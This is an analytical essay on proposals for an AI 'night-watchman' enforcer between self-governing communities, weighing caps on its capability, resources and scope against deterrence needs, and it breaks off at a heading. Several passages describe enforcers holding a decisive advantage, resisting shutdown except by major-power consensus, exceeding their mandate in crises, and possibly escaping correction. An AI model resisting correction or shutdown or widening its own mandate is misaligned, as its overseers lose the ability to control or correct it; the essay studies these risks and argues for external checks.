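# Deliberately limiting the capabilities, resources and scope of an AI that enforces rules between communities

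## What is a limited enforcer, and what has been proposed?

A limited enforcer is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that upholds a short list of rules between self-governing communities, and whose builders deliberately give it less capability, fewer resources or narrower duties than they could have. The idea comes from proposals for a long-term future in which people live in many different societies and no single one takes over the others. Each community runs its own affairs, with its own AI systems and resources, but all of them live under a few shared rules, typically a ban on conquest and a right for every person to leave. Something has to uphold those rules, and since 2005 several writers have suggested that an AI could do it. The more recent writers agree fairly well on what this enforcer should do, but how strong it should be has received much less attention.

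### Nozick's framework

The idea of many communities under a common set of rules comes mainly from the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick thinks people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all. Even if a single best society existed, he argues, nobody could design it in advance. He prefers what he calls a filter, in which people try out many communities, leave or change the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. This requires less knowledge than designing a society, because people only need to know what to reject. He describes utopia as "a framework for utopias", where anyone may gather followers for a vision of the good life but may not force it on others. Communities can be as strict as they like, so long as nobody had to join. One may censor books, and another may insist on equal sharing with no opting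 out.

Nozick treats this framework as equivalent to the night-watchman state, or minimal state, of classical liberal theory. Such a state protects its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and otherwise leaves them alone.

The framework needs protection from "imperialistic" utopians, Nozick's term for people willing to force everyone into one pattern, who will oppose it for as long as anybody disagrees with them. Utopians who merely want their own community to exist can support the framework, and so can those who hope to persuade everyone else to join. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick noted in a 1978 essay that about six percent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a voluntary socialist commune. He speculated that socialists feel tempted to impose their system because they sense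 how few would volunteer for it. Followers of any demanding way of life that attracts few people could feel the same temptation.

Protecting people's freedom to leave a community matters as much as preventing conquest, because the filter stops working once people cannot leave. Nozick therefore gives a possible central authority the job of enforcing each person's right to leave, stopping invasions, and settling quarrels that communities cannot settle peacefully themselves. Enforcing the right to leave requires judgment as well as force. Someone may want to leave after the community has paid for their education in return for a promise of later work, or after committing a crime there, and children may not know that other communities exist.

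Nozick asks how to ensure that such an authority does its job and nothing more, but he does not answer the question. He says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances about controlling "a central authority powerful enough to perform its appropriate functions". He also leaves open whether the framework would have a central authority.

The framework has since drawn interest from people who think about advanced AI. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Max Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed writing from the AI alignment, rationalist and effective altruist communities and judged Nozick's picture to be arguably the closest thing they have to a consensus about a good future. Ramsahoye's conditions for making it work include containing expansionist cultures and legally protecting movement in and out of communities. These two conditions can conflict. In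 a part of the article written by Aaron Aggarwal, a community closes its borders and filters its information to keep out a dominant culture, which also traps its own members. A rule of leaving every community alone would therefore fail to protect people's ability to leave.

Writers give different reasons for making the enforcer an AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought government agencies were too slow to deal with technologies that let ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. Eric Neyman's reason, in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), is that rival powers might be able to agree on a written specification for the AI and then verify that its training followed it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human.) One reader of Neyman's post added that operators can wipe an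 AI inspector's memory, unlike a human's, so that nothing leaves the inspected site except a report on the banned activity. Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to a world with advanced AI, argues mainly from distance in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Help from another star would arrive too late, so every settled star system needs its own enforcer. Forethought suggests that software with backups, error correction and mathematical proofs of correctness might make that enforcer reliable enough.

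### Three kinds of limit, and checks from outside

Builders can limit such a system in three ways. A capability cap limits how capable the enforcer is or may become, including by improving itself. Goertzel's AI, for instance, has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. A resource cap limits the computing power, energy, money, machines or weapons the enforcer may hold. For example, the communities might let it keep enough interceptors to stop any one community's fleet, but too few to stop five fleets at once. A scope limit restricts what the enforcer may watch, judge or act on. Neyman would leave one-off murders and small disputes to national governments.

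The caps on capabilities and resources overlap, since more computing power makes the enforcer more capable. Scope limits restrict what the enforcer is supposed to do without reducing what it can do, so they protect the communities only while the enforcer follows them. If its training went wrong or somebody tampered with its orders, an enforcer told to ignore everything except invasions could still do anything the two caps allow.

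An external check is any person, community or system outside the enforcer that can refuse, correct, disarm or replace it. Examples include a court that interprets the enforcer's rules and a group of communities able to shut it down. Some checks work only if the enforcer cooperates. Suppose a council has the formal right to retire an enforcer that has a decisive advantage, meaning that no other party or group of parties could successfully resist it. The council's vote then takes effect only if the enforcer honours it. To retire an enforcer that refuses to go, the communities would need enough combined strength to defeat it, and whether they have that strength depends partly on how much they gave the enforcer.

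### What each proposal limits

Goertzel (2012) proposes an "AI Nanny" in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity until it's better understood?*. It is the one prominent proposal with a capability cap at its centre. He imagines a system "somewhat above the human level", by which he means perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be inhibited from rapidly changing its intelligence and from changing its goals, and it would have a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is arbitrary. Goertzel wanted the cap because he thought that nobody knew how to keep an AI's goals intact through radical self-improvement, and that a system that didn't attempt it would be much easier to build. While it was in charge, humanity could work out what kind of superintelligence it wants. He also considers a Nanny that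 would permanently prevent the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

In other respects the Nanny is hardly limited at all. It has access to worldwide surveillance, controls a massive number of robots, and is connected to robot factories and self-driving cars. Its goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that would threaten its ability to do its work. When critics asked how it would stop somebody from building a smarter rival, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. So even with the cap, the Nanny is far more capable than everyone it oversees. The safeguards for those people, like the cap, are built into the Nanny itself. It has a strong inhibition against doing anything a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it. It is also supposed to stay open to the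 suggestion that it has misread its goals, though Goertzel concedes that it might misread that instruction as well.

Some of the later proposals draw on an older idea, the "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used this name for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. Bostrom remarked that such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security. Its scope would be narrow, but it could not be weak, because a machine that a coalition of communities could disarm would lack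 the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition. The whole arrangement might still qualify as a singleton, because Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone adopts and jointly enforces.

In August 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, combined Bostrom's term with Nozick's and proposed a "night watchman Singleton". It would guarantee a baseline of security to its citizens, human or AI, and do nothing else. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. Dalrymple built the narrow scope into the system's goal. A citizen scores zero if they suffer no violation of their boundaries and have basic access to natural resources, and below zero otherwise. The system's score is that of its worst-treated citizen, so treating many people well cannot make up for a serious violation against one. Since the maximum is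 zero, improving anyone's life beyond that point would not raise the score. Dalrymple set no cap on the watchman's strength. In 2023 he added that a watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps only to defend such boundaries, including the aggressor's own. He also acknowledged that a single failure of the watchman's robustness would lose everything.

Neyman arrived at nearly the same idea independently, and later learned that Dalrymple and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had been considering similar ideas in 2022. His watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. Its core duties are to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that could overpower it. Neyman also wants it to block premature claims to outer space, entrenched AI-enforced authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations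 between states. One commenter objected that these additions would put off the governments whose consent the plan needs.

Unlike Goertzel, Neyman wants the enforcer to grow stronger. His watchman "can and should self-improve", partly so that it can safely permit others to have better AI, and it might earn resources by taking part in the world economy. He expects peace to be fairly easy to keep because the watchman will be by far the most capable AI and will make sure it stays that way. A consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it, but it would resist every other attempt to shut it down. Neyman also sketches weaker versions. If countries refuse to hand over the necessary forces, the watchman might rely on diplomacy alone. If they cannot trust a single system, an American and a Chinese watchman might oversee each other's side, or the tasks of deciding on an action, verifying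 that it is within the rules and carrying it out might be split among separate systems.

Of the proposals, Forethought's nightwatchman most explicitly combines narrow rules with overwhelming strength. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry one. Its code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The inhabitants of each star system would otherwise mostly govern themselves. Forethought also suggests contract enforcement and taxes for public goods as possible additions. Within each system, the nightwatchman would hold a decisive advantage, and no probe could leave without a copy of it. In a footnote, Forethought asks that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, be far below one.

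Legitimate authorities could update the nightwatchmen's policies, for example after a general vote to add a prohibition. Forethought notes that remote settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre as the universe expands, so authorities could no longer update the nightwatchmen there. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off around then, but nothing would then prevent a settlement from creating suffering within its own borders.

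| Proposal | Capability cap | Resource cap | Scope limit | External check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, AI Nanny | Yes: mildly superhuman, no rapid self-change | No: surveillance and robots worldwide | Slight: mandate extends to disease and scarcity | None specified; must hand over to a smarter AI within 200 years |
| Bostrom, singleton as quiet enforcer | No | No | Possible | Inhabitants might set its goals but could not threaten it |
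| Dalrymple, night watchman Singleton | None stated | None stated | Yes: baseline security | None stated |
| Neyman, night-watchman ASI | No: should improve itself | No: may earn more | Yes, with additions | Amendment or retirement by consensus of major powers |
| Forethought, nightwatchman | No: decisive advantage | No: must outmatch the colony | Yes: narrow universal code | Policy updates from legitimate authorities |

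Scope and strength are separate choices, and the proposals combine them differently. Goertzel limits the enforcer's abilities but gives it a broad mandate. Dalrymple, Neyman and Forethought give it a narrow mandate and don't limit its strength. Forethought also mentions a sovereign AI with neither limit, which would make all the important decisions in each star system, but considers this too great a loss of freedom. An enforcer with few duties and modest strength appears only in Neyman's fallback versions, chiefly the one that relies on diplomacy. Forethought also quotes a comment in which Avi Parrack imagines "a very robust and capable yet verifiably restrained system". By "restrained" he means that there is proof of how the system will behave, not that it should be weak.

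The recent writers had an understandable reason to limit the enforcer's scope rather than its strength. A cap on strength might weaken its power to keep the peace, whereas a narrow mandate would not. But this choice makes safety depend almost entirely on the scope limit. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Great strength also tends to widen the scope again, because an enforcer that must remain the strongest has to monitor anything that could overtake it. Neyman's watchman would block or audit other people's attempts to train powerful AI. Forethought's might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system, even though the rules it enforces can be stated in one sentence.

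The dispute is therefore more about how strong the enforcer should be than about what its duties are. Should it have only enough strength to deter violations by making would-be violators expect to lose, so that enough communities acting together could still overrule it? Or would an enforcer limited in this way eventually face a community that had grown too strong for it to stop?

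## Why not build the strongest enforcer possible?

The argument for a very strong enforcer is that if nobody can beat it, hardly anybody will try, and those who do will lose quickly. Neyman gives an example in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The enforcer sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and warns it that the invasion will fail, because the enforcer is far more powerful. A rational Russia then gives up. If it carries on, the enforcer destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. An enforcer that Russia could hope to defeat might have to fight a long war or let the invasion happen.

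Four arguments nonetheless support limiting the enforcer's strength. The enforcer may be wrong, people may be unfree under a power they cannot resist, communities may not believe such a power's promises, and they may refuse to create it. If everyone knows the enforcer is well behaved, only the argument about freedom still applies in full.

### The argument from error

The argument for limiting an enforcer is that its goals or rules may turn out to be wrong. A mistaken enforcer can do only as much harm as its strength allows, so a limited one does less damage. Because a mistaken enforcer may also resist correction, other people can be sure of correcting it only if it is weak enough for them to overpower.

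Forethought wants its nightwatchmen to hold a decisive advantage, but it also explains well how they could go wrong. Their rules might be bad. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while rogue actors could get around a code that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. The software might also be faulty. If every nightwatchman runs the same program, one bug affects every settled star system at once. Using several different designs would limit the spread of a bug but raise the chance that at least one design is faulty. With ten independent designs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, that chance is almost 10 per cent, and a single lawless star system might endanger all the others.

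Limiting an enforcer's power limits the harm it can do only if it acts alone. An enforcer too weak to conquer anybody could still side with an aggressor, and the two together might be unstoppable.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) asks why a superintelligent authority would ever accept being corrected or shut down. The authority might value accepting correction, but ensuring that it does is the alignment problem again. Its architecture might make escape impossible no matter how clever it is, but nobody has shown how to build one that does. Or it might simply lack the ability to escape. Rost sets this last possibility aside because it contradicts the assumption that the authority is vastly more capable than people. A capability cap works by giving up that assumption. Rost also allows that a system might decide to accept correction because people's trust would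 help it govern, though this may only be another way of valuing correction.

The best objection is that an enforcer doesn't need these limits if people have verified that it behaves well. Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchmen it proposes without strong guarantees of good behaviour. It therefore in effect accepts the argument from error, and relies on future verification to make the chance of error extremely small.

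The case for limiting the enforcer weakens as the chance of a serious flaw falls, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a strong enforcer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed one would destroy everything the communities value. The expected loss is 1 per cent of what they value. If a limited enforcer is just as likely to be flawed, but the communities would manage to disarm it after losing a tenth of what they value, the expected loss is 0.1 per cent. The limits therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.9 percentage points. If conquest by one community would also destroy everything, the limits are worth having only if they raise the chance of conquest by less than about 0.9 percentage points. If better verification cuts the chance of a flaw to 1 in 10,000, that threshold falls to about 0.009 percentage points.

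One reply is that verification can show that the enforcer follows its specification, but not that the specification is right. A reader of Neyman's post asked what the enforcer should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. A proof that the enforcer will prevent invasions doesn't settle whether that would count as an invasion. Another reader doubted that the enforcer would have only the values its job requires, citing emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can change its behavior much more widely.

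These are good reasons to expect some error to remain, but how much strength to give up depends on what the communities could do to one another. Forethought worries about false vacuum decay, a speculative process in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy all matter in its path. If one community could trigger it, a weak enforcer's failure to stop it would be as irreversible as any mistake by a strong one. The risk of error is a much better reason to limit the enforcer when communities could recover from the worst violation.

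### The argument from freedom

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. On his definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. In Pettit's example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider holds the reins.

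Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this definition to superintelligent machines. Sparrow argues that people would not be free under such a machine even if it were friendly and consulted them before acting. Free citizens must be able to stop their government, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and people could not overthrow a superintelligence. A guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not change this, because it would still be able to. Sparrow would be satisfied only if the machine were incapable of acting against people's interests, and doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. A machine with fixed motives might also hold on to a mistaken idea of what those interests are.

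Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Sparrow's premises also support a milder conclusion. If domination comes from power that people cannot resist, communities could stay free under an enforcer they can overthrow.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people by replacing the machine with God. Even if an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God never intervened in the world, he could still interfere in people's choices, and they could neither control his interference nor remove him. Each of Sparrow's reasons therefore seems to apply to God as well. Anyone who would be glad for such a God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises, and Luck suggests that losing freedom in this sense might not be so bad. Luck also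 points out that Pettit himself once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state without domination.

One can answer that someone might accept the rule of Luck's God, which is good by definition, and still refuse the rule of a machine that people have built and judged from evidence to be very probably good. But this answer relies on the chance of error again. The argument from freedom avoids relying on it only for people who share Pettit's view so fully that they would object to the God as well.

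Republicanism, the philosophical tradition Pettit belongs to, raises another difficulty, because communities can also dominate one another. A small community that stays independent only because a large neighbour leaves it alone is unfree by Pettit's definition, whatever the enforcer is like. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that states cannot reliably secure freedom by balancing one another's power, and should work towards a global state. On this view, an enforcer too weak to prevent such domination leaves people as unfree as one that is too strong.

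A limited enforcer also would not free every community equally. If it takes a coalition to overthrow the enforcer, a small community is safe from it only while larger ones are willing to help. Pettit requires citizens to have an equal share in controlling those who govern them, but a check that depends on military strength gives most of the control to the strongest communities. A council with equal votes would share control more fairly, but it would still need the strong communities' help whenever the enforcer refused to obey.

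### When people cannot follow the enforcer's reasoning

Pettit's test is one of six that Rost uses to judge proposals for giving an AI a role in government. Rost applies them to an imaginary authority similar to the strong, narrow enforcers of recent proposals. It is far more capable than any human institution, but a constitution confines it to a field such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. It still fails four of the tests, and the failures come from the gap in capability between it and human institutions, not from the details of any one design.

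| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people judge the reasons given for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | Failure that technical progress might cure |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
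| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it deal only with matters that lower levels of government cannot handle? | Structural failure that better design might cure |
| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might cure |

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest level able to make them well. The authority fails this test because its duties tend to grow. Legislatures give it more work when they see it doing well. In a crisis it exceeds its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the intervention succeeded. Many problems also have no clear boundaries, so it can always find a connection between its own field and the next. Rost thinks that clear legal limits, enforced by an independent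 reviewer, might restrain this growth. The authority also lacks resilience because everything depends on one system, a problem that several systems checking one another might solve.

Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to preserve. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the first problem, but the second would remain, and existing political theory does not explain how people could judge or contest decisions they cannot understand.

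Rost's most useful finding for the design of an enforcer is that the checks on an authority can all fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether it has met its inflation target and appoint somebody else. But all of these checks rely on legislators and their advisers being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an authority's overseers lose that ability, they can no longer assess its explanations, question it usefully or tell when it deserves a penalty. Adding a court and an audit office to the legislature gives little extra protection if none of the three can follow what the enforcer is doing.

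A critic might say that this result was certain from the start, because Rost applies tests from democratic theory to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, since central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This only partly answers the criticism. Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the authority well enough to keep the usual checks working, so checks fail beyond that point by definition. It is less obvious that several apparently separate checks would fail at the same point, and the criticism does not undermine that finding.

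Nobody knows how capable an enforcer can become before its overseers can no longer follow its reasoning. The communities' own AI systems might help them follow a more capable enforcer, though people would then have to trust those systems. Capping only the enforcer's resources would not be enough, because an enforcer with few weapons might still talk its reviewers into anything if they couldn't understand its reasoning. Its resources still need a cap, because even an enforcer that everybody understands could dominate them if it owned nearly all the weapons.

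### The argument from credible restraint

Strength can also make an enforcer worse at deterrence, at least in theory. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the game theorist Roger Myerson points out that a threat gives people no reason to behave well if they expect to suffer anyway. The deterrent value of a threatened punishment is therefore proportional to the chance of punishment after a violation minus the chance of the same punishment without one.

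Suppose a community thinks a limited enforcer would punish a violation with probability 0.9 and would attack the community without cause with probability 0.1. Committing a violation then raises the community's chance of being harmed by 0.8. A stronger enforcer is certain to punish a violation, but the community trusts it less and puts the chance of an attack without cause at 0.5, so a violation raises the chance of harm by only 0.5. If punishment and an attack without cause would each do 100 units of harm, the limited enforcer deters any violation worth less than 80 units to the community, while the stronger one deters only violations worth less than 50.

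The example holds the size of the punishment fixed, but a stronger enforcer might punish more severely. If it could inflict a loss of 200 units, a difference of 0.5 in the probability of punishment would deter any violation worth less than 100 units, making it the better deterrent. But a community that obeyed every rule would still expect to lose 100 units, so it would have a strong motive to escape from the enforcer or destroy it.

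Strength can make others trust a country less. Myerson reasons that war is dangerous for weak countries, so people readily believe that they will fight only for vital interests. Weak countries instead struggle to convince others that they would fight at all. A strong country can limit the damage it suffers in a war, so others doubt that it will hold back if they comply. The strongest party may therefore have the most trouble convincing others that it will show restraint.

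The experience of strong states gives some support for limiting an enforcer's power. According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), they get their way through coercion only about a third of the time, often because their targets fear punishment even if they comply. The figure may be low partly because states that expect to lose may give way before anyone makes a threat, and those cases are not counted.

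*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, uses a survey experiment to measure how power affects the credibility of both a country's threats and its promises of restraint. In March 2018, the researchers asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a 2025 crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam. When China was stronger, respondents rated its threat about 0.4 points more believable on a five-point scale, and its promise of restraint about 0.2 points less believable. On balance, greater Chinese power made them less willing to resist.

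The experiment confirms that strength damages trust, but in this case it increased fear more than it reduced trust. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent was unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so more power could make the threat much more convincing. Where people already believe a threat, as they may when an enforcer can defeat any single community, more power might add little fear and still reduce trust. Nobody has tested this, and members of the public imagining a crisis may not react as the leaders of a threatened community would.

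The experiment also points to the best objection, which is that an enforcer can earn trust without being weak. When China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, respondents trusted its promise more and found its threat no less believable. They were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Myerson himself advises powerful countries to build a reputation for obeying international law and to let independent observers judge their conduct. In an earlier monograph, *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* (2007), he argued that outside limits on a great power's use of force can increase its influence. An AI might earn even more trust than a country if communities could inspect its code and training. They might then put the chance of an unprovoked attack close to zero, which would give a very strong enforcer a difference of nearly 1.0.

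Two further points favour a strong enforcer. Promises of restraint are easier to believe from an enforcer that only deters attacks, because others can see every day that nothing happens to those who comply. An enforcer with a decisive advantage also may not need deterrence, as in Neyman's example, where it can destroy Russia's weapons whatever Russia believes.

Even so, trust would matter while such an enforcer was being built, because a frightened community could then attack it with some hope of success. Trust would also matter afterwards if the enforcer had to do more than wait for invasions. When an enforcer closes down a factory or blocks the training of a new AI system, the community has to give something up and may well wonder what the next demand will be. Independent judges are also less reassuring when the enforcer could safely ignore them. The argument from restraint is therefore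 a reason to put the enforcer under limits that others can see and enforce. It supports making the enforcer weaker only to the extent that inspection and reputation fail to provide enough trust.

### The argument from consent

Finally, an overwhelmingly strong enforcer might never be built, even if it would have behaved well, because communities might not agree to it. They already have weapons and AI systems of their own, and some of them must hand over resources to create the enforcer while the others refrain from sabotaging it. Each will ask what would happen if the enforcer turned against it, and a community that could not survive this has good reason to refuse.

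Neyman is optimistic about agreement and compares the negotiations to those over the United States Constitution, in which the states compromised on slavery and representation because they all had much to gain from a union. He also expects AI to help find compromises. Several readers of his post disagreed. One doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Another observed that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though impartial people could be found. A third pointed out that the possibility of war shapes today's negotiations. If the enforcer bans war, who gets what will depend on what happens instead when talks fail, and a power that expects to do worse under the new rules may reject them.

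Limiting the enforcer addresses only some of these worries. It reassures communities that fear the enforcer itself, but not those that expect to gain from their own military strength, because any effective enforcer would take that advantage away.

Consent may also be unnecessary. Another reader described how one country could gain a decisive advantage for a time and launch the enforcer alone. The argument would then fail as a prediction, though one could still object that nobody else agreed. There is a similar moral problem with binding later generations. Neyman imagines England in 1700 signing a treaty that gave it the whole Milky Way outside the Earth in exchange for its parts of Canada. He thinks people today should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving up. The same reasoning applies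 to founders who agree to an enforcer that nobody can ever remove. If the enforcer is limited, later generations can withdraw their ancestors' consent.

The main objection to limiting the enforcer is that communities may also reject one that is too weak to protect them. Joining may require a community to accept inspections, give up some weapons and contribute to the enforcer's upkeep. If a large neighbour could defeat the enforcer, a small community that disarmed would be worse off than before.

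Powerful and weak communities are likely to disagree about how strong the enforcer should be. A powerful community has the most to lose from an enforcer that could destroy it, and may favour a weak one because that leaves room for conquest. A small community already could not survive an attack by its neighbours, so it might accept an enforcer stronger than all of them if the enforcer seemed more impartial than they are. The claim that communities will accept only an enforcer they could survive is therefore most plausible for the strongest communities, whose agreement is also the hardest to do without. Small communities will want to know whether a limited enforcer could deter their largest neighbour from attacking.

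## How much strength does deterrence need?

A threat deters a violation when the violator expects to lose more from punishment than it gains from the violation. The economic theory of law enforcement starts from this comparison, which Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). If G is a community's gain from a violation, F is its loss if punished, and p is the probability of punishment, the threat works when p × F is greater than G. *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon* applies this condition to illegal forest clearing, which goes ahead wherever the profit per hectare exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

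This condition does not include the violator's total strength. The enforcer has to notice a violation, work out who committed it and inflict the loss, but it need not succeed every time. If a community gains 1 from a violation and loses 3 when punished, the threat works as long as the enforcer punishes more than one violation in three.

Working out who is responsible may be the hardest part. A missile can be traced to its launch site, but a computer virus or an engineered germ may come from anywhere. Mistakes about guilt weaken a threat in the same way as the fear of an unprovoked attack in Myerson's argument. If the enforcer punishes 60 per cent of violators, but an obedient community has a 30 per cent chance of being punished for another community's violation, then violating adds only 0.9 to its expected loss. That is less than the gain of 1, so the threat fails.

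Becker concluded that penalties should be high when catching offenders is expensive. A limited enforcer could likewise make up for sparse surveillance with heavier punishments. But later economists identified conditions in which high fines are a poor substitute for catching people, and heavier punishments also do more harm to anyone punished wrongly.

### Hurting without conquering

An enforcer can often inflict a large loss on a community that it could never defeat. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Thomas Schelling (1966) distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force is used to seize, disarm or expel an opponent, and how much is enough depends on how much the opponent has. The power to hurt gives the opponent a reason to comply. The opponent's own power to hurt does not cancel it, because two sides can do each other terrible damage even though they cannot both overpower each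 other. Schelling observed that nobody doubted the Russians could destroy people and buildings in New York or Chicago, even though nobody believed they could capture either city.

An enforcer with 50 warships would lose any battle for the territory of a community with 1,000. But the community would still have good reason not to attack a neighbour if a few of the enforcer's ships could reach the power stations and computing centres it depends on, and if losing these would hurt it more than the attack could benefit it.

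The ships have to survive long enough to do this. A community that could destroy all 50 in a surprise attack would have nothing to fear from them, so deterrence depends on the force that would remain after such an attack. Schelling adds that a party's willingness to hurt somebody depends on what it might suffer in return. An AI enforcer with copies in many places might fear retaliation less than a government with cities to lose, but a violator could still retaliate against the cities of the smaller communities the AI protects.

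Threats also require knowledge that brute force does not. The enforcer must know what the community's leaders value, and the leaders must understand which actions will bring punishment and that they can avoid it by complying. But a threat can achieve things that force alone cannot. Schelling remarks that one cannot even lead a horse to water by force, only drag it. If a community locks its people in, an enforcer relying on force would have to fight its way in and carry them out, whereas a credible threat might persuade the leaders to open the gates.

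### Deterring many communities at once

An enforcer that can punish any single community may still fail if several misbehave at the same time. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, used a classroom to illustrate this in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In a quiet class, the teacher can focus on the one child who throws a spitball, and the others learn not to try it. In an unruly class, she is too busy breaking up a fight to deal with spitballs, so the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. The same teacher and children could end up in either situation.

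*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, analyses this problem with game theory and computer simulations. Kleiman's simplest version has two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. Al chooses first. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of punishment and an expected loss of $7.50, less than the cost of obeying. Al can see that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, so both break it and the authority punishes one of them. If the authority could punish two people, both would obey and it would punish nobody. It can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that it will punish Al if both break the rule. Al then obeys, and Bob obeys too because he would be certain to be punished if he didn't.

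The same reasoning extends to communities. Suppose ten communities would each gain 1 by violating a shared rule and lose 3 if punished, but the enforcer can punish only one of them before the rest have secured their gains. If all ten violate and the enforcer picks its target at random, each expects to lose only 0.3, so it does better by violating. A community that violates alone is certain to lose 3, so it does better by obeying. The expected loss equals the gain when there are three violators and falls below it when there are more, so any community that sees three others violating will want to join them.

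One remedy is more force. An enforcer able to punish four communities at once would impose an expected loss of 1.2 on each, even if all ten violated the rules. The other remedy is to announce a fixed order of punishment. The first community on the list then faces a certain loss of 3, so it complies. Because the first complies, the second would be punished if it violated, so it complies too, and the same reasoning applies down to the tenth. All ten are deterred without any punishment being carried out, and the enforcer needs only a quarter of the force that the first remedy requires.

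Kleiman and Kilmer's simulations support a more gradual version, which they call dynamic concentration. The authority concentrates on a few offenders until they behave, then uses the freed capacity to take on more. This took less punishment than punishing at random to tip a population from widespread violation to widespread compliance, especially when the authority gave warnings first. The result depends on offenders hearing the threats and responding to them. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, notes that programmes of this kind warn the people concerned explicitly and directly.

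In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) tested the idea on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were behind on their property taxes. The district could take money from only about 400 people's bank accounts a month. It pursued one randomly chosen group in its usual way, notifying everyone at once and later going after some of the largest debts. In the other group, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a deadline, on average six weeks away, and moved others up the list as people paid. Over five months, it took money from the accounts of 531 people in one group and 533 in the other, but collected 9.2 per cent more from the ranked group. Correcting for a few large payments reduced the improvement to about 7.5 per cent.

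Announcing an order therefore helped, but much less than in the example of the ten communities. Kapon and colleagues give some of the reasons. People rarely think more than two or three steps ahead, while the tenth community has to predict what the nine before it will do. The Lima scheme avoided this problem by waiting for one batch of people to pay before threatening the next. People also take time to comply, even when complying is clearly in their interest, and the enforcer has to keep capacity in reserve to punish them until they do. Communities with good AI advisers could probably follow ten steps of reasoning, but dismantling a fleet would still take time. The experiment is also weak evidence about armed communities, because the taxpayers of Lima could not fight the tax office.

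### Whether the enforcer would carry out its threat

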